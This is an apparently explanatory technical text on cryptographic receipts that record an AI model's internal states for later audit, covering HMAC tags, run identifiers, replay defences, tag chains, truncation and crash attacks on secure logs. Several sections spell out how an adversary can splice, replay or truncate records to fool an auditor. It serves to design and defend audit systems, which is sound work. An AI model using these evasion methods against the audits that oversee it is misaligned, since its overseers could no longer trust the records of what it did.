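| Model | Layers per block | Time without recording | Time with recording | Increase | Storage per request |
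|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 341 ms | 389 ms | 14% | 3.75 MB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 341 ms | 355 ms | 4% | 0.84 MB |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 339 ms | 391 ms | 15% | 3.16 MB |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 339 ms | 363 ms | 7% | 0.88 MB |

Recording adds more delay during training, when the system must also hash parameters and gradients (the values used to adjust the parameters). Full training runs on the same two models took 11% to 36% longer. Hashing usually accounted for most of the delay, because training has to stop until the hashing finishes.

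Computing the tag adds very little time. For a 200-byte record, HMAC with SHA-256 processes seven 64-byte blocks, which would take between one and two microseconds at the speed Dhekne measured. A designer who wants to reduce the overhead of receipts should therefore record fewer or smaller states, since a shorter tag or a weaker algorithm would save almost nothing.

### Why a recomputed digest can differ

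An auditor may want to check a digest by rerunning the model on the same input and hashing the new activations. This often fails even when the receipt is genuine, because of the same rounding differences that can change a router's choice of experts. The bfloat16 format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so it has no 257. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. But adding the two 1s first and then adding their sum to 256 gives 258.

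Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, which can change the result. Ong and colleagues list other causes of such differences, including the GPU's software version, the program that carries out each operation, and how the system divides a layer among several GPUs.

Recomputed activations often differ from the originals. Ong and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B generate text one token at a time for 2,000 requests, then recomputed the activations by processing all the tokens together. For each request, they compared the two versions of the 4,096-number vector representing the 2,048th generated token. About 8.5% of the numbers, or roughly 350 per vector, differed in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size. A difference in just one number is enough to change the digest.

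Rounding the numbers before hashing them does not solve the problem, because two nearly equal values can fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If each of 8,192 numbers had only a 0.1% chance of rounding differently, the two digests would match about 0.03% of the time.

A verifier should therefore never treat a mismatch with a recomputed digest as proof of forgery. Jin and colleagues use two separate checks. They first hash the stored tensor and require an exact match with the recorded digest, which shows whether anyone has changed the tensor since it was recorded. They then rerun the computation and require the new numbers to be close to the stored ones, which they couldn't check from a digest alone. Both checks require the original tensor to be kept.

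Discrete states such as Belay's z₂ mostly avoid this difficulty. Small rounding differences change the scores of the 16 candidates, but the recorded value changes only if two candidates are almost tied for first place. If they are exactly tied, Belay's model always picks the lower-numbered candidate.

### What others can read in a receipt

A tag does not hide the record's contents, so anyone who obtains the receipt above can read that z₂ was 4, which model ran and where the event occurred. Replacing the state with its digest conceals a large tensor fairly well, but not a state with few possible values. An adversary who sees the digest of z₂ can hash all 16 candidates and pick the one that matches.

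If a state might reveal something private about a user's prompt, the designer has to encrypt it or keep it elsewhere. For login tokens, Fu and colleagues suggest storing sensitive data on the server and putting only a random identifier in the token. A receipt could similarly contain a random reference to an encrypted record, along with a digest of the encrypted bytes. The tag would cover the digest so that nobody could substitute another record.

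## Binding records to one run and one order

The tag in the receipt format above covers a run identifier and a position as well as the state. The easiest way to see what those two fields do is to leave them out. Suppose the recorder computes each tag over an event name and a value only:

T = HMAC_K(name, value)

Belay's receipts identify both the run and the order, so the attacks below work only against this weaker format.

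### Splicing records from two runs

An adversary holds the receipts from both runs on the prompt (1, 1, 2, 1): the natural run (z₂ = 4, z₃ = 5) and the altered run (z₂ = 12, z₃ = 13). An auditor asks for the receipts of the natural run, and the adversary tries two false packages:

| Check | z₂ = 12 (altered run) with z₃ = 5 (natural run) | z₂ = 12 with z₃ = 13 (both from the altered run) |
|---|---|---|
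| Tag on z₂ | Valid | Valid |
| Tag on z₃ | Valid | Valid |
| Transition: z₃ = (5·z₂ + 1) mod 16 | Fails, because 5·12 + 1 gives 13 | Passes |
| Answer: z₃ mod 8 = 5 | Passes | Passes |

Every tag is valid because the recorder wrote every record. The verifier can detect the first package only by checking the arithmetic, and can do that only because Belay's model follows a known formula. For a large language model, nobody usually has a formula that predicts one internal state from the one before it, so even this crude mixture might pass.

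The second package passes every check, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the natural run used 12. A rule that rejects every z₂ except 4, the value the auditor can work out from the prompt, would also reject genuine evidence of an altered state, because the altered run had the same prompt and really used 12. The rule also wouldn't stop a company from hiding the altered run by submitting the natural run's receipts for it, because those agree with the prompt, the formula and the answer.

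The adversary can even use an unaltered run. The prompt (4, 4, 4, 1) gives z₂ = 12, z₃ = 13 and the answer 5, as do 255 others among the 65,536 possible prompts.

### Run identifiers

The remedy is to give each run its own identifier and include it in every tag:

T = HMAC_K(run, name, value)

Say the natural run is 7f3a90c2 and the altered run is b81e04d7. If the adversary submits the altered pair unchanged, the verifier finds the wrong identifier in both records. If the adversary changes the identifier to 7f3a90c2, the tags no longer match. Belay calls a receipt tied to one run an exact receipt, and the verifier rejects it for any other run, even one that passed through the same state. (Belay also uses abstract receipts, which stay valid across runs by design.)

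This works only if the verifier knows which identifier to expect. If it only checks that all the records carry the same identifier, the complete package from b81e04d7 will pass. One solution is for the recorder to give the user the identifier along with the answer, so the user can later pass the identifier to the auditor. The recorder should also tag an opening record with the identifier and the prompt, and a closing record with the identifier and the answer. Otherwise an adversary could attach a genuine package to a prompt that the model never received in that run.

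Some receipt systems in use lack this protection. ZeroClaw Labs' *Tool Receipts* describes receipts for AI agents, language models that act by calling other software. Each receipt has a tag that covers the tool's name, its inputs, its result and a timestamp. According to a copy of *Tool Receipts*, all conversations use the same key until the program restarts. A receipt from one conversation would therefore verify in another, and the timestamp would reveal the substitution only if the verifier knew when each conversation took place and the two did not overlap. ArdurAI's *Execution Receipt v0.1* includes an identifier for the trace, another for the step, and a value that the software generates before the first step of each run.

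Identifiers also have to be long enough that two runs are unlikely to share one. The example 7f3a90c2 has 32 bits, and if the recorder picks identifiers of that length at random, there is an even chance of a repeat after about 77,000 runs. With 128 bits, the chance of a repeat after a billion runs is less than 2 in 10²¹.

### Three forms of replay

An adversary can replay a single record within its own run, records from another run, or an entire old package, and each kind of replay requires a different defense.

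| What the adversary replays | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A record within the same run | A state was 4 at step 1 and 12 at step 3, and the adversary submits the step 1 record for both | A position in each tag |
| Records from another run | The pair z₂ = 12, z₃ = 13 | A run identifier in each tag |
| A whole old package | Monday's complete package, submitted as evidence about Tuesday | Something that the verifier supplied or remembers |

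Belay's model uses z₂ only once, so replay within a run can't happen if each event has its own name. But a language model goes through the same layers for every token, so the same event name comes up thousands of times in a run.

A tag alone cannot reveal that someone has replaced the current package with a complete older one, because the older package is exactly what the recorder wrote. *Formal Verification of Permission Voucher* (2024) demonstrates the problem with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks. In the model, a server that checks only the authentication code accepts the same message more than once. The attack disappears when the server also checks a single-use value in each message. Dhekne ran a similar test on Modelstamp by substituting an older model file and its correctly tagged record for the current ones. Modelstamp accepted them, as Dhekne had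 predicted, because an HMAC does not show when the key holder computed it.

### Challenges, counters and lists

To reject an old package, the verifier needs information from outside the package. It can send a challenge, keep a counter or keep a list of the identifiers it has already accepted.

A challenge, also called a nonce, is a new random value that the verifier sends before the run starts. The recorder includes it in the tags, so an old package contains the wrong value. In *Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (2026), a server sends an electricity meter a new random value for each check, and the meter computes an HMAC over that value and a hash that summarizes the data under test.

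The server checks the meter's present condition, but an auditor often asks about a run that has already finished. If the recorder adds the challenge only when it hands over the package, the tag shows that the handover was recent but not when the run took place. An auditor who wants evidence of a recent run has to be involved before the run starts.

The verifier must store each challenge until the reply arrives, then compare the reply with it. *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (2020) keeps outstanding challenges in a numbered table. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) examined Veraison, open-source software that checks evidence about the state of computers. Veraison issued a challenge for each session, but two of its schemes, both for a type of security chip called a TPM, never compared it with the one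 in the evidence, so they would have accepted an old reply. Veraison also repeated the session's challenge in its final report, which made it look as if freshness had been checked.

A repeated challenge also makes an old reply valid again. *Code Attestation with Compressed Instruction Code* (2011) recommends challenges of at least four bytes for a battery-powered device that a verifier checks every hour for three months. If those roughly 2,200 challenges are random, the chance of any repeat is about 0.06%. A verifier that checks millions of runs needs longer challenges.

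With a counter, the recorder and verifier don't need to communicate before the run. The recorder numbers its runs, and the verifier remembers the highest number it has accepted and rejects anything that isn't higher. Each side stores only one number, but that number must never decrease. If someone restores the verifier from last week's backup, it will accept last week's packages again. *Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment* (2026) explicitly excludes this kind of rollback from its proof that old messages are rejected. A counter also must not restart from zero when it reaches its maximum. *ZK-ACE* (2026), an authorization scheme for blockchains, rejects further transactions at that point.

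Counters are awkward when runs overlap. If run 18 finishes first and the verifier accepts it, run 17 will look old when it arrives.

Some systems use a counter as the challenge. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) describes a small device that ignores any request whose challenge is not higher than the last one it accepted, which it stores in memory that ordinary software cannot change. This protects the device from old requests as well as the verifier from old replies. *TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar counter to audit the path that a program takes on such a device. If the log fills the memory before the program ends, the device sends what it has and waits for approval, which comes with the next challenge. The challenges also put these partial logs in order.

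With a list, the verifier stores every run identifier it accepts and rejects any second use. Runs can arrive in any order, but the list keeps growing. A million runs a day with 16-byte identifiers would add nearly 6 GB a year. The verifier can limit this growth by deleting entries from before a cutoff and rejecting every package from before it. *Beyond Memory* (2026) notes that in a system for long-lived agents, the cutoff can keep blocking replays after the system deletes an old request, but the evidence needed to reconstruct the original decision is gone.

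The verifier must check the list and update it in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, an adversary could submit two copies at once, and both might pass before the verifier recorded either. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to permissions for agents' actions. The component that carries out the action marks the permission as used in the same step, so a crash can't leave the action done and the permission still valid.

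| Method | What the verifier stores | Old package that nobody has submitted before | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Unanswered challenges | Rejected | The verifier skips the comparison or repeats a value |
| Counter | The highest run number accepted | Accepted if its number is high enough | A restored backup lowers the number, or overlapping runs arrive out of order |
| List of used identifiers | Every identifier accepted, or those since a cutoff | Accepted, unless it is from before the cutoff | The list loses entries, or two copies arrive at once |

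The third column matters most for an audit. If nobody has examined Monday's run, the adversary can submit that run's package on Tuesday and pass both the counter and list checks. A challenge prevents this, and so does a run identifier that the auditor obtained independently. Counters and lists are better suited to a verifier that routinely receives every package. Dhekne also mentions timestamps from a trusted authority, which would show when a run took place but require the verifier to trust that authority's clock.

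### Position numbers and tag chains

The simplest way to protect the order within a run is to number the records and include the number in the tag:

tⱼ = HMAC_K(run, j, recordⱼ)

If an adversary swaps two records, their numbers are out of order, and changing the numbers invalidates the tags. The verifier can check each record separately, so if one is lost, it can still check the others.

A tag chain also includes the previous tag:

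tⱼ = HMAC_K(run, j, recordⱼ, tⱼ₋₁)

The chain starts from a fixed value t₀, such as 32 zero bytes. For the natural run, leaving out the opening record to keep the example short, the recorder computes:

1. t₁ = HMAC_K(7f3a90c2, 1, "z₂ = 4", t₀)
2. t₂ = HMAC_K(7f3a90c2, 2, "z₃ = 5", t₁)
3. t₃ = HMAC_K(7f3a90c2, 3, "y = 5", t₂)

Each tag depends on every earlier record, so t₃ covers the whole run.

### Proof that the chain detects changes

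The claim is that any package the verifier accepts for a run matches the recorder's genuine records for that run from the first record to wherever the package ends, with nothing changed, inserted or moved. The proof requires that nobody without the key can forge a tag, that no two different inputs produce the same bytes, and that the recorder tags only one record at each position in a run.

1. Suppose the claim is false. Let j be the first position where the package differs from the genuine trace, either because the record is different or because the genuine trace had already ended.
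2. All the records before j are genuine. HMAC always gives the same tag for the same input, so the tags before j are genuine too, including tⱼ₋₁.
3. The verifier accepts position j only if the package contains a valid tag for the run identifier, j, the false record and tⱼ₋₁.
4. The recorder never tagged that input. At position j of this run it tagged the genuine record or nothing at all, and everything else it tagged has a different position or a different run identifier.
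5. The adversary has therefore produced a valid tag for an input that the key holder never tagged. That is a forgery, which the first condition rules out.

For example, if the adversary swaps the records for z₂ and z₃, the first difference is at position 1, where they need a tag for "z₃ = 5" that the recorder never made. The proof does not rule out a package that stops early, since such a package matches the genuine trace up to the point where it stops. Detecting missing records at the end requires a separate method.

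*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially this proof for an AI agent's memory log. Its formula includes a position and the previous tag but no run identifier, so it is safe only if each key protects a single log or the entries themselves identify the log. Suppose the natural and altered runs share a key and the tags contain no run identifier. The adversary submits the altered run's whole chain as evidence about the natural run. The two chains first differ at position 1, where the adversary needs a tag for "z₂ = 12" following t₀. The recorder made that tag during the altered run, so step 4 of the proof fails and the package passes.

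Starting each chain with a record of the prompt would not solve this. Both runs had the same prompt, so both chains would have the same first tag, and the adversary could take everything after that tag in one chain and attach it to the first record of the other.

### Choosing between them

The proof also holds for position numbers alone, because step 4 doesn't use the previous tag. If run identifiers never repeat and the recorder never tags two records at the same position, a chain adds no protection against alteration, replay or reordering.

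Position numbers and chaining give different results when the recorder breaks the second of those rules. Suppose it crashes, restarts the run under the same identifier and begins again at position 1. The first attempt had z₂ = 4 and z₃ = 5, but in the second an intruder changed these states to 12 and 13. With position numbers alone, the adversary can repeat the original splice by combining z₂ = 12 from the second attempt with z₃ = 5 from the first. In a chain, the tag on z₃ = 5 covers the tag on z₂ = 4, so the mixture fails. Either complete attempt would still pass, so the recorder should use a new identifier after a restart.

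A chain also lets someone keep a single 32-byte tag elsewhere as a commitment to everything recorded up to that point. But the recorder has to compute the tags one after another, and if storage loses both a record and its tag, the verifier can't check the next record.

A chain can still show where a change occurred. If the verifier checks each record against the previous tag as stored in the package, altering one record causes only that record's check to fail. If it uses tags it has recomputed, every later check fails too. For this reason, *TrajMark* (2026), which marks the recorded steps of coding agents, links each step to the mark actually present before it.

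Another option is to compute one tag over the complete trace. Caulfield and colleagues do this because their devices have little memory. One of their test programs made 3,225 jumps between parts of its code and produced a 12,900-byte log. A 32-byte tag for each jump would have added 103,200 bytes. With a single tag, the verifier has to wait for the whole log (or a partial one) before checking it, and can't tell which entry someone changed.

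A chain of plain hashes is as weak as a plain hash stored beside a record. *Pollard* (2026), a system that records and replays the steps of AI agents, hashes each step together with its position and the previous hash, but an adversary who controls the storage can still rearrange the steps and recompute every hash.

### Parallel computation

Belay's model computes z₂, then z₃, then the answer, so a single sequence describes it accurately. Larger systems do many things at once. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, experts A and B may process the same token simultaneously, and a later step C combines their results. A recorder that keeps one sequence has to put either A or B first, perhaps based on whose message arrived a microsecond earlier. If A comes first, an auditor might think A could have influenced B, although neither received anything from the other.

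The recorder can avoid this by listing, for each event, the events whose results it used:

| Event | Predecessors |
|---|---|
| A | Opening record |
| B | Opening record |
| C | A and B |

This is a partial order, meaning that some pairs of events have an order and others do not. Both A, B, C and B, A, C are consistent with the table. The tag for an event covers the tags of all its predecessors:

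tₑ = HMAC_K(run, e, recordₑ, tags of e's predecessors)

Here e is an identifier that occurs only once in the run. The list of tags needs a fixed order and a stated length, so that two different lists can't produce the same bytes. The earlier proof still works if we replace the first false position with a false event whose predecessors are all genuine. Such an event must exist, because no event can come before itself.

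In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) record an AI agent's actions as events, each of which lists its parents. Two events are concurrent if neither is an ancestor of the other. The recorder also numbers every event and links it to the previous one by a hash, but Rhodes and Kang treat this sequence as only one way of writing the events down. To replay a run as a single sequence, they place parents before their children and use the recorder's numbers to break ties. Two events that change the same resource must have an order, since the result could depend on which came first.

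It makes sense for receipts to keep both the single sequence and the parent links too. The parent links show which events depended on which, but they give only a partial order. If no later event used an event, no other tag covers it in that order, so an adversary could remove it more easily. In the single sequence, another tag covers every event except the last.

A list of parent links can be incomplete even if its tag is valid. If the instrumentation doesn't detect that C also used a cached result, the recorder will tag a list that omits it. It also helps to record that an expected input never arrived. *What Information Survives Authenticated Byzantine Communication?* (2026) does this in a protocol for networks where some computers may behave dishonestly. In each round, every computer signs a record containing its own previous record and those it received from its neighbors, with a special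 symbol for any that were missing or malformed. The symbol lets a reader distinguish these cases from a reference that was left out. The signed records grow quickly because they contain complete copies of earlier ones, whereas a receipt needs only 32 bytes for each predecessor.

### The order of recording and the order of use

A valid chain shows the order in which the recorder tagged the events, which may differ from the order in which the system used the states. A GPU runs in parallel with the main processor, so the recorder may receive a state well after the next step has used it.

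For example, when a large language model reads a prompt, it typically passes many tokens through the first layer together, then through the second, and so on. If the recorder later reads the saved expert choices one token at a time, it will tag the first token's choice in the last layer before the second token's choice in the first layer. The chain will still verify, even though its order doesn't match the order in which the model made the choices.

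To record the order of use, the instrumentation has to assign the position when the system reads the state. The recorder can compute the tag later, as long as it keeps that position. On a single device, one counter that increases with every read is enough. With several devices, each can keep its own counter, and parent links can connect an event on one device to the result that device received from another.

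Timestamps cannot reliably show the order of events on two devices, because the devices' clocks may differ by more than the time between the events. Rhodes and Kang treat ordinary clock times as advisory and rely on a time that the recorder assigns, but that is the time when an event was recorded, not when it happened. In Belay's model, the wiring fixes the order, because the part that computes z₃ cannot start until it has received z₂.

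## Detecting missing records

A package can pass every check on its run and order and still be missing records. The verifier can detect this only by comparing the package with information it already has, and the information it needs depends on what is missing.

| What is missing | Typical cause | What the verifier has to know |
|---|---|---|
| A record in the middle of a trace | Someone deleted it from storage | Only that positions have no gaps |
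| The last records of a trace | Someone cut the trace short, or the machine crashed | How long the trace was, or what its final record looks like |
| A whole run | Someone withheld the package | That the run took place |
| An event that the recorder never recorded | The recorder was too busy, or didn't observe that part of the system | Which events such a run must contain |

### A five-record example

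Suppose the recorder writes five records for the natural run of Belay's model and links them in a numbered tag chain.

| Position | Record | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening record with the prompt (1, 1, 2, 1) | t₁ |
| 2 | z₂ = 4 | t₂ |
| 3 | z₃ = 5 | t₃ |
| 4 | y = 5 | t₄ |
| 5 | The sentence that the system generated | t₅ |

If an adversary deletes record 3 and its tag, the remaining positions are 1, 2, 4, 5, and the adversary can't renumber the last two records without invalidating their tags. The verifier can also detect the deletion from the chain, because t₄ covers t₃, which is now missing. Either method is enough to detect the deletion, but only the position numbers show how many records are missing.

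If the adversary deletes records 4 and 5 instead, the remaining positions are 1, 2, 3 and all three tags are correct. An honest recorder would have produced the same package if the run had ended after z₃, so no check on these three records alone can reveal the deletion.

In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik pointed out that an attacker could truncate several earlier secure logs, including Schneier and Kelsey's, while they were still on the machine that wrote them. They considered the attack realistic because an intruder wants to delete the most recent entries, made just before the break-in.

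### Required events, closing records and registers

Belay's model always computes z₂, z₃ and an answer, so its verifier can keep a fixed list of required events. In a large language model, the number of events varies with the length of the text, but the verifier can sometimes calculate it. If a model has 40 layers with experts and processes 1,000 tokens, there must be 40,000 routing decisions. An AI agent chooses its steps as it runs, so nobody can list them all in advance.

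A list of required records exposes a missing one only if the verifier enforces the list. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tested receipts that show a receiver admitted a message. In 1,600 checks on faulty evidence, the verifier accepted 100 packages, all of which lacked a receipt and were checked under a policy that made receipts optional. In a separate test where the policy required receipts, the verifier rejected all 50 packages that lacked them.

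A closing record can include the total number of events, here five. An adversary who deletes records 4 and 5 must then also delete the closing record to hide the deletion, so the verifier must reject any package without one, or at least treat it as incomplete. A closing record doesn't help during a run, or after a run that crashed before the recorder could write it.

Ma and Tsudik describe a variation by Bellare and Yee in which the log adds a count of its entries at the end of each time period. The count reveals whether entries are missing from a period, but an adversary can still remove the latest periods and their counts without detection.

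To detect a missing run, the verifier must be notified when the run starts. In Schneier and Kelsey's system, the logging machine sends its starting key to the trusted machine, which then expects a valid log. If the logging machine gets no valid reply in time, it writes a special closing record with the time and the reason. Without that record, an attacker could later delete the whole log and claim that the reply never arrived.

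Before the model processes a prompt, the AI system could send the run's identifier to a register that the auditor controls. Numbering the runs is a partial substitute. If runs 16 and 18 arrive without run 17, the auditor can see the gap, but the numbering doesn't reveal whether the adversary has withheld the latest runs.

### Checkpoints held elsewhere

During a long run, the recorder can send out checkpoints, which are authenticated statements of the trace's current length and latest tag. In the agent memory log designed by Wu and colleagues, checkpoints cover both the log's length and a digest of its contents, so a shortened log doesn't match. Someone has to keep the newest checkpoint out of the adversary's reach, because a log cut back to 4,000 records still matches the old checkpoint for 4,000 records.

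Suppose the recorder sends a checkpoint after every k records. The adversary can remove undetected only the records written since the last checkpoint, at most k − 1 of them. With k = 1,000 and a trace of 4,999 records, the last checkpoint covers the first 4,000, so the adversary can remove the other 999 undetected.

The next table applies this to a run of a million records. Each checkpoint takes 88 bytes: 16 for the run identifier, 8 for the length, 32 for the latest tag and 32 for the checkpoint's own tag.

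| Records between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage elsewhere | Most records that can vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 88 MB | 0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 880 KB | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 88 KB | 999 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 8.8 KB | 9,999 |

These figures don't include the time a checkpoint takes to arrive. If the recorder writes 500 records a second and a checkpoint takes two seconds to arrive, another 1,000 records are exposed.

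An adversary who can block checkpoints is a bigger problem, because the verifier can't tell a blocked checkpoint from a slow run that hasn't reached its next thousand records. The recorder can solve this by sending checkpoints at fixed times, even when there are no new records, so that the verifier notices when one is missing. At 500 records a second and one checkpoint every 10 seconds, about 5,000 records are at risk. If the verifier tolerates one missed checkpoint before it raises an alarm, that number doubles.

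Schneier and Kelsey let the designer adjust the reporting interval, even while the system is running. If they expected attackers to capture a machine about once a minute, they would have it report at least once or twice a minute.

The remedies cover different kinds of absence:

| Remedy | Removed tail | Missing run | Event never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of required events | Detected if the events are on the list | Not detected | Detected if the event is on the list |
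| Closing record with a count | Detected once the run has ended | Not detected | Not detected |
| Checkpoints held elsewhere | Detected up to the last checkpoint | Detected if the run reached a checkpoint | Not detected |
| Register of opened runs | Not detected | Detected | Not detected |

If an event is not on any list, an auditor can discover it only through another account of the run, such as one kept by a second writer.

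### Running aggregates and old tags

A recorder can also protect the end of a trace without contacting another machine. It keeps one running tag for the whole trace, called an aggregate, and uses a new key for each record. After five records, the aggregate is:

T₅ = G(K₁, M₁) ⊕ G(K₂, M₂) ⊕ G(K₃, M₃) ⊕ G(K₄, M₄) ⊕ G(K₅, M₅)

Here G(K, M) is the keyed tag of record M under key K. To cut the trace back to three records, an adversary needs T₃. They could get it by combining T₅ with the tags of records 4 and 5, which would cancel those two out, but computing those tags requires K₄ and K₅, which the recorder has already overwritten. This protection holds even if the adversary takes over the machine after the fifth record and finds T₅ in its memory.

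The protection disappears if the adversary can find T₃ in storage. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness in KennyLoggings, which stores its tags unencrypted beside the records. An adversary who deletes records 4 and 5 and presents the old T₃ as the current tag succeeds every time. The tag chain in the five-record example has the same weakness because t₃ is stored with record 3.

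Another system, QuickLog2, avoids the problem by storing no intermediate tags, but its auditor then learns only that something in the log has changed. Zhao and colleagues built Nitro as a compromise. It logs the requests that programs make to the Linux operating system, and stores an encrypted copy of the aggregate from time to time. For each record, it does the following:

1. It computes the record's tag with the current key K and combines it with the aggregate T.
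2. It derives a new key and a new secret state from the current state S, using a function whose outputs look random to anyone without S. If it is going to store the aggregate, it also derives a mask X.
3. It stores T ⊕ X if a copy is due.
4. It overwrites the old key and state.

An adversary who takes over later finds only the newest state and can't compute the earlier masks from it, so the stored copies are useless to them. The auditor has the starting key and state and can recompute everything.

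Zhao and colleagues define the security of such a system with a game. The adversary chooses a series of records and receives the final aggregate, an encrypted copy of every earlier aggregate, and the current key and state. The adversary wins by changing or removing at least one of those records and still presenting a correct aggregate. Zhao and colleagues proved that the chance of winning is negligible if the keyed functions behave like random functions. The definition allows the adversary to add records after receiving the key and state.

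The definition also covers only records that Nitro has already tagged. Zhao and colleagues assume that Nitro finishes tagging the records of a break-in slightly before the intruder gains full control.

Experimenters tested Nitro on two attack scenarios, 20 times each. In one, an intrusion generated 25 relevant system calls, and the experimenters kept only the first few, choosing the cutoff at random. Nitro's auditor detected the change every time and correctly identified the unmodified records.

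### Records lost under load

An overloaded recorder can lose records even without an adversary. Zhao and colleagues ran seven demanding workloads 30 times each on a machine with 36 logical processor cores and measured how much log data each system lost.

| System | Protection | Lowest loss | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | One aggregate tag | 30.9% | 98.0% |
| eAudit with Nitro's tags added | Aggregate tag with encrypted copies | 9.8% | 52.1% |
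| eAudit | None | 0% | 4.9% |
| Nitro | Aggregate tags with encrypted copies | 0% | 2.2% |

QuickLog2 lost over 90% of records in six of the seven workloads. It depends on Linux's standard logging software, which discards records when it can't keep up. Compiling the Linux kernel was the easiest workload for every system.

The eAudit results show that losses depend on the logger's design as well as its cryptography. Adding Nitro's tagging method to eAudit, a fast logger without tags, increased its losses about 35-fold, yet Nitro used the same method and lost less than the original eAudit. One reason is that Nitro gives each core its own key and aggregate, so the cores don't wait for each other. Nitro also moves records out of memory less often and makes them much smaller. In a mail-server test, its average record took 24 bytes, compared with 850 in the standard Linux log.

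Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in demanding workloads and 2 to 10 times better in everyday ones such as web browsing. NoDrop, which guarantees to lose no records, averaged more than 10 times Nitro's overhead.

If the recorder drops an event before tagging it and giving it a position, the remaining records form an unbroken chain and the verifier detects nothing. But if it drops a record after tagging it, the verifier finds a gap that looks like tampering.

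The recorder should therefore number events as it observes them. When it has to drop some, it can write a tagged record listing the lost positions, for example 812 to 851. The auditor still doesn't know what happened at those positions, but knows that 40 events are missing and that the recorder reported the loss. The recorder can also avoid the loss by pausing the model until recording catches up, but this slows the model down.

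### Crashes as cover for deletion

Nitro keeps its current aggregate in memory, so a power failure would erase it. An adversary can exploit this by deleting the latest records, erasing the keys and the aggregate, and then crashing the machine. *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* (Blass and Noubir, 2017) showed that earlier logs with changing keys were vulnerable to such attacks because the result looks the same as a real crash.

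A crash is a believable innocent explanation for missing records because of how computers write to disk. The operating system first holds new data in a temporary memory called a cache, and a crash erases whatever hasn't yet reached the disk. The key can also be lost when the recorder replaces it, because the system may delete the old key before it stores the new one, and a crash between the two steps leaves neither.

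Blass and Noubir's solution, SLiC, encrypts each record and writes it to a position in the file that looks random to anyone without the key. A real crash destroys the latest records, wherever they are in the file. An adversary can't tell which records are the latest, so they can only delete at random. The verifier can work out where each record belongs, so it can tell a crash from a deletion.

Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li found in *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) that this fails if the adversary can watch the file as it grows. The adversary can save a copy after record 1,000, restore it after record 50,000, delete the keys and crash the machine. A real crash just after record 1,000 could have left the same file. Avizheh and colleagues conclude that a verifier that can't trust any key information after the crash needs outside help to distinguish an attack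 from an accident.

They therefore assume that the machine has a small protected memory for keys, which the adversary can read and change only after taking over the machine. Their scheme keeps two keys there. One changes with every record, and the other at random, on average once every m records. A crash can destroy a key only while the machine is replacing it, so an accidental crash will rarely destroy both.

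The verifier calculates which values the slower key could have for a log of the given length, and rejects the log if the stored key isn't one of them. An adversary who shortens the log can't restore an earlier key, so the attack succeeds only if the current key is also a possible value for the shorter log.

The verifier still has to write off some records. If the cache holds up to c records, a normal crash can damage any of the last c in the file, so the scheme gives no guarantee for those. For an adversary who removes c + ℓ records, Avizheh and colleagues put the chance of success at no more than:

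(1 − 1/m)^ℓ / (⌊c/m⌋ + 1)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. In their tests, the machine logged up to 500 events a second and could hold them in the cache for 30 seconds, so c was about 15,000, and they set m to about the same value. The scheme is much better at exposing large deletions than small ones. With c and m both at 16,384, an adversary who removes a further 30,000 records, or one minute's worth, escapes detection up to 8% of the time. Removing a further 100,000 instead lowers that figure to about 0.1%.

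With a smaller m, the scheme would detect shorter deletions, but real crashes would destroy both keys more often. Avizheh and colleagues suggest adding more slow keys that change at different rates. Their scheme took about 40 seconds to log just over a million events on a desktop computer, compared with 95 seconds for SLiC and 2 seconds without protection.

*Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019) describes a way to recover lost records as well as detect their loss. The method combines each new record with several cells of a table, typically five, so that the contents survive if some cells are lost. It can recover about √n lost records out of n, or 1,000 out of a million, and uses 12% more space than the records alone.

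A simpler method works if the system can reach an outside machine. The recorder sends that machine a checkpoint only after storage confirms that the records it covers are on disk. If one of those records is later missing, an interrupted write can't be the cause. An interrupted write could still explain missing records after the last checkpoint, so the verifier should report those as possibly missing, not as proof of tampering.

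### Locating the damage

After finding a mismatch, a verifier must also determine how much of the trace is still usable. The table compares four arrangements for a million records with 32-byte tags.

| Arrangement | Storage for tags | Where the verifier can locate one altered record | What it can still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tag per record | 32 MB | The exact record | All other records |
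| One tag per batch of 1,000 | 32 KB | The batch | All other batches |
| Running aggregate, with an encrypted copy every 1,000 records | 32 KB | The interval between two copies | Everything up to the last matching copy |
| One tag for the run | 32 bytes | Somewhere in the run | Nothing |

The choice also affects speed. According to Zhao and colleagues, KennyLoggings' tag for every record adds 5% to storage and 40% to running time.

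Koisser and Sadeghi (2023), in *Accountability of Things*, reduce storage by relying on a trusted notary. Each device sends the notary a hash and a timestamp for every log entry. At the end of each hour, the notary combines the hashes into one and keeps it, with a few check bits for each fraction of a second. If the log later fails to match the hourly hash, the check bits show which fraction of a second contains the change. The notary stores about 8 KB per device per hour, however many entries there are.

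Designers can combine digital signatures in a similar way so that anyone can check a log. Ma and Tsudik measured three such schemes, which took about 6, 12 and 30 milliseconds per entry. In *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes* (2017), Hartung later broke the two faster ones and found errors in their security proofs. In *Practical and Robust Secure Logging from Fault-Tolerant Sequential Aggregate Signatures* (2017), Hartung, Kaidel and colleagues developed combined signatures that resist truncation and tolerate some damaged records.

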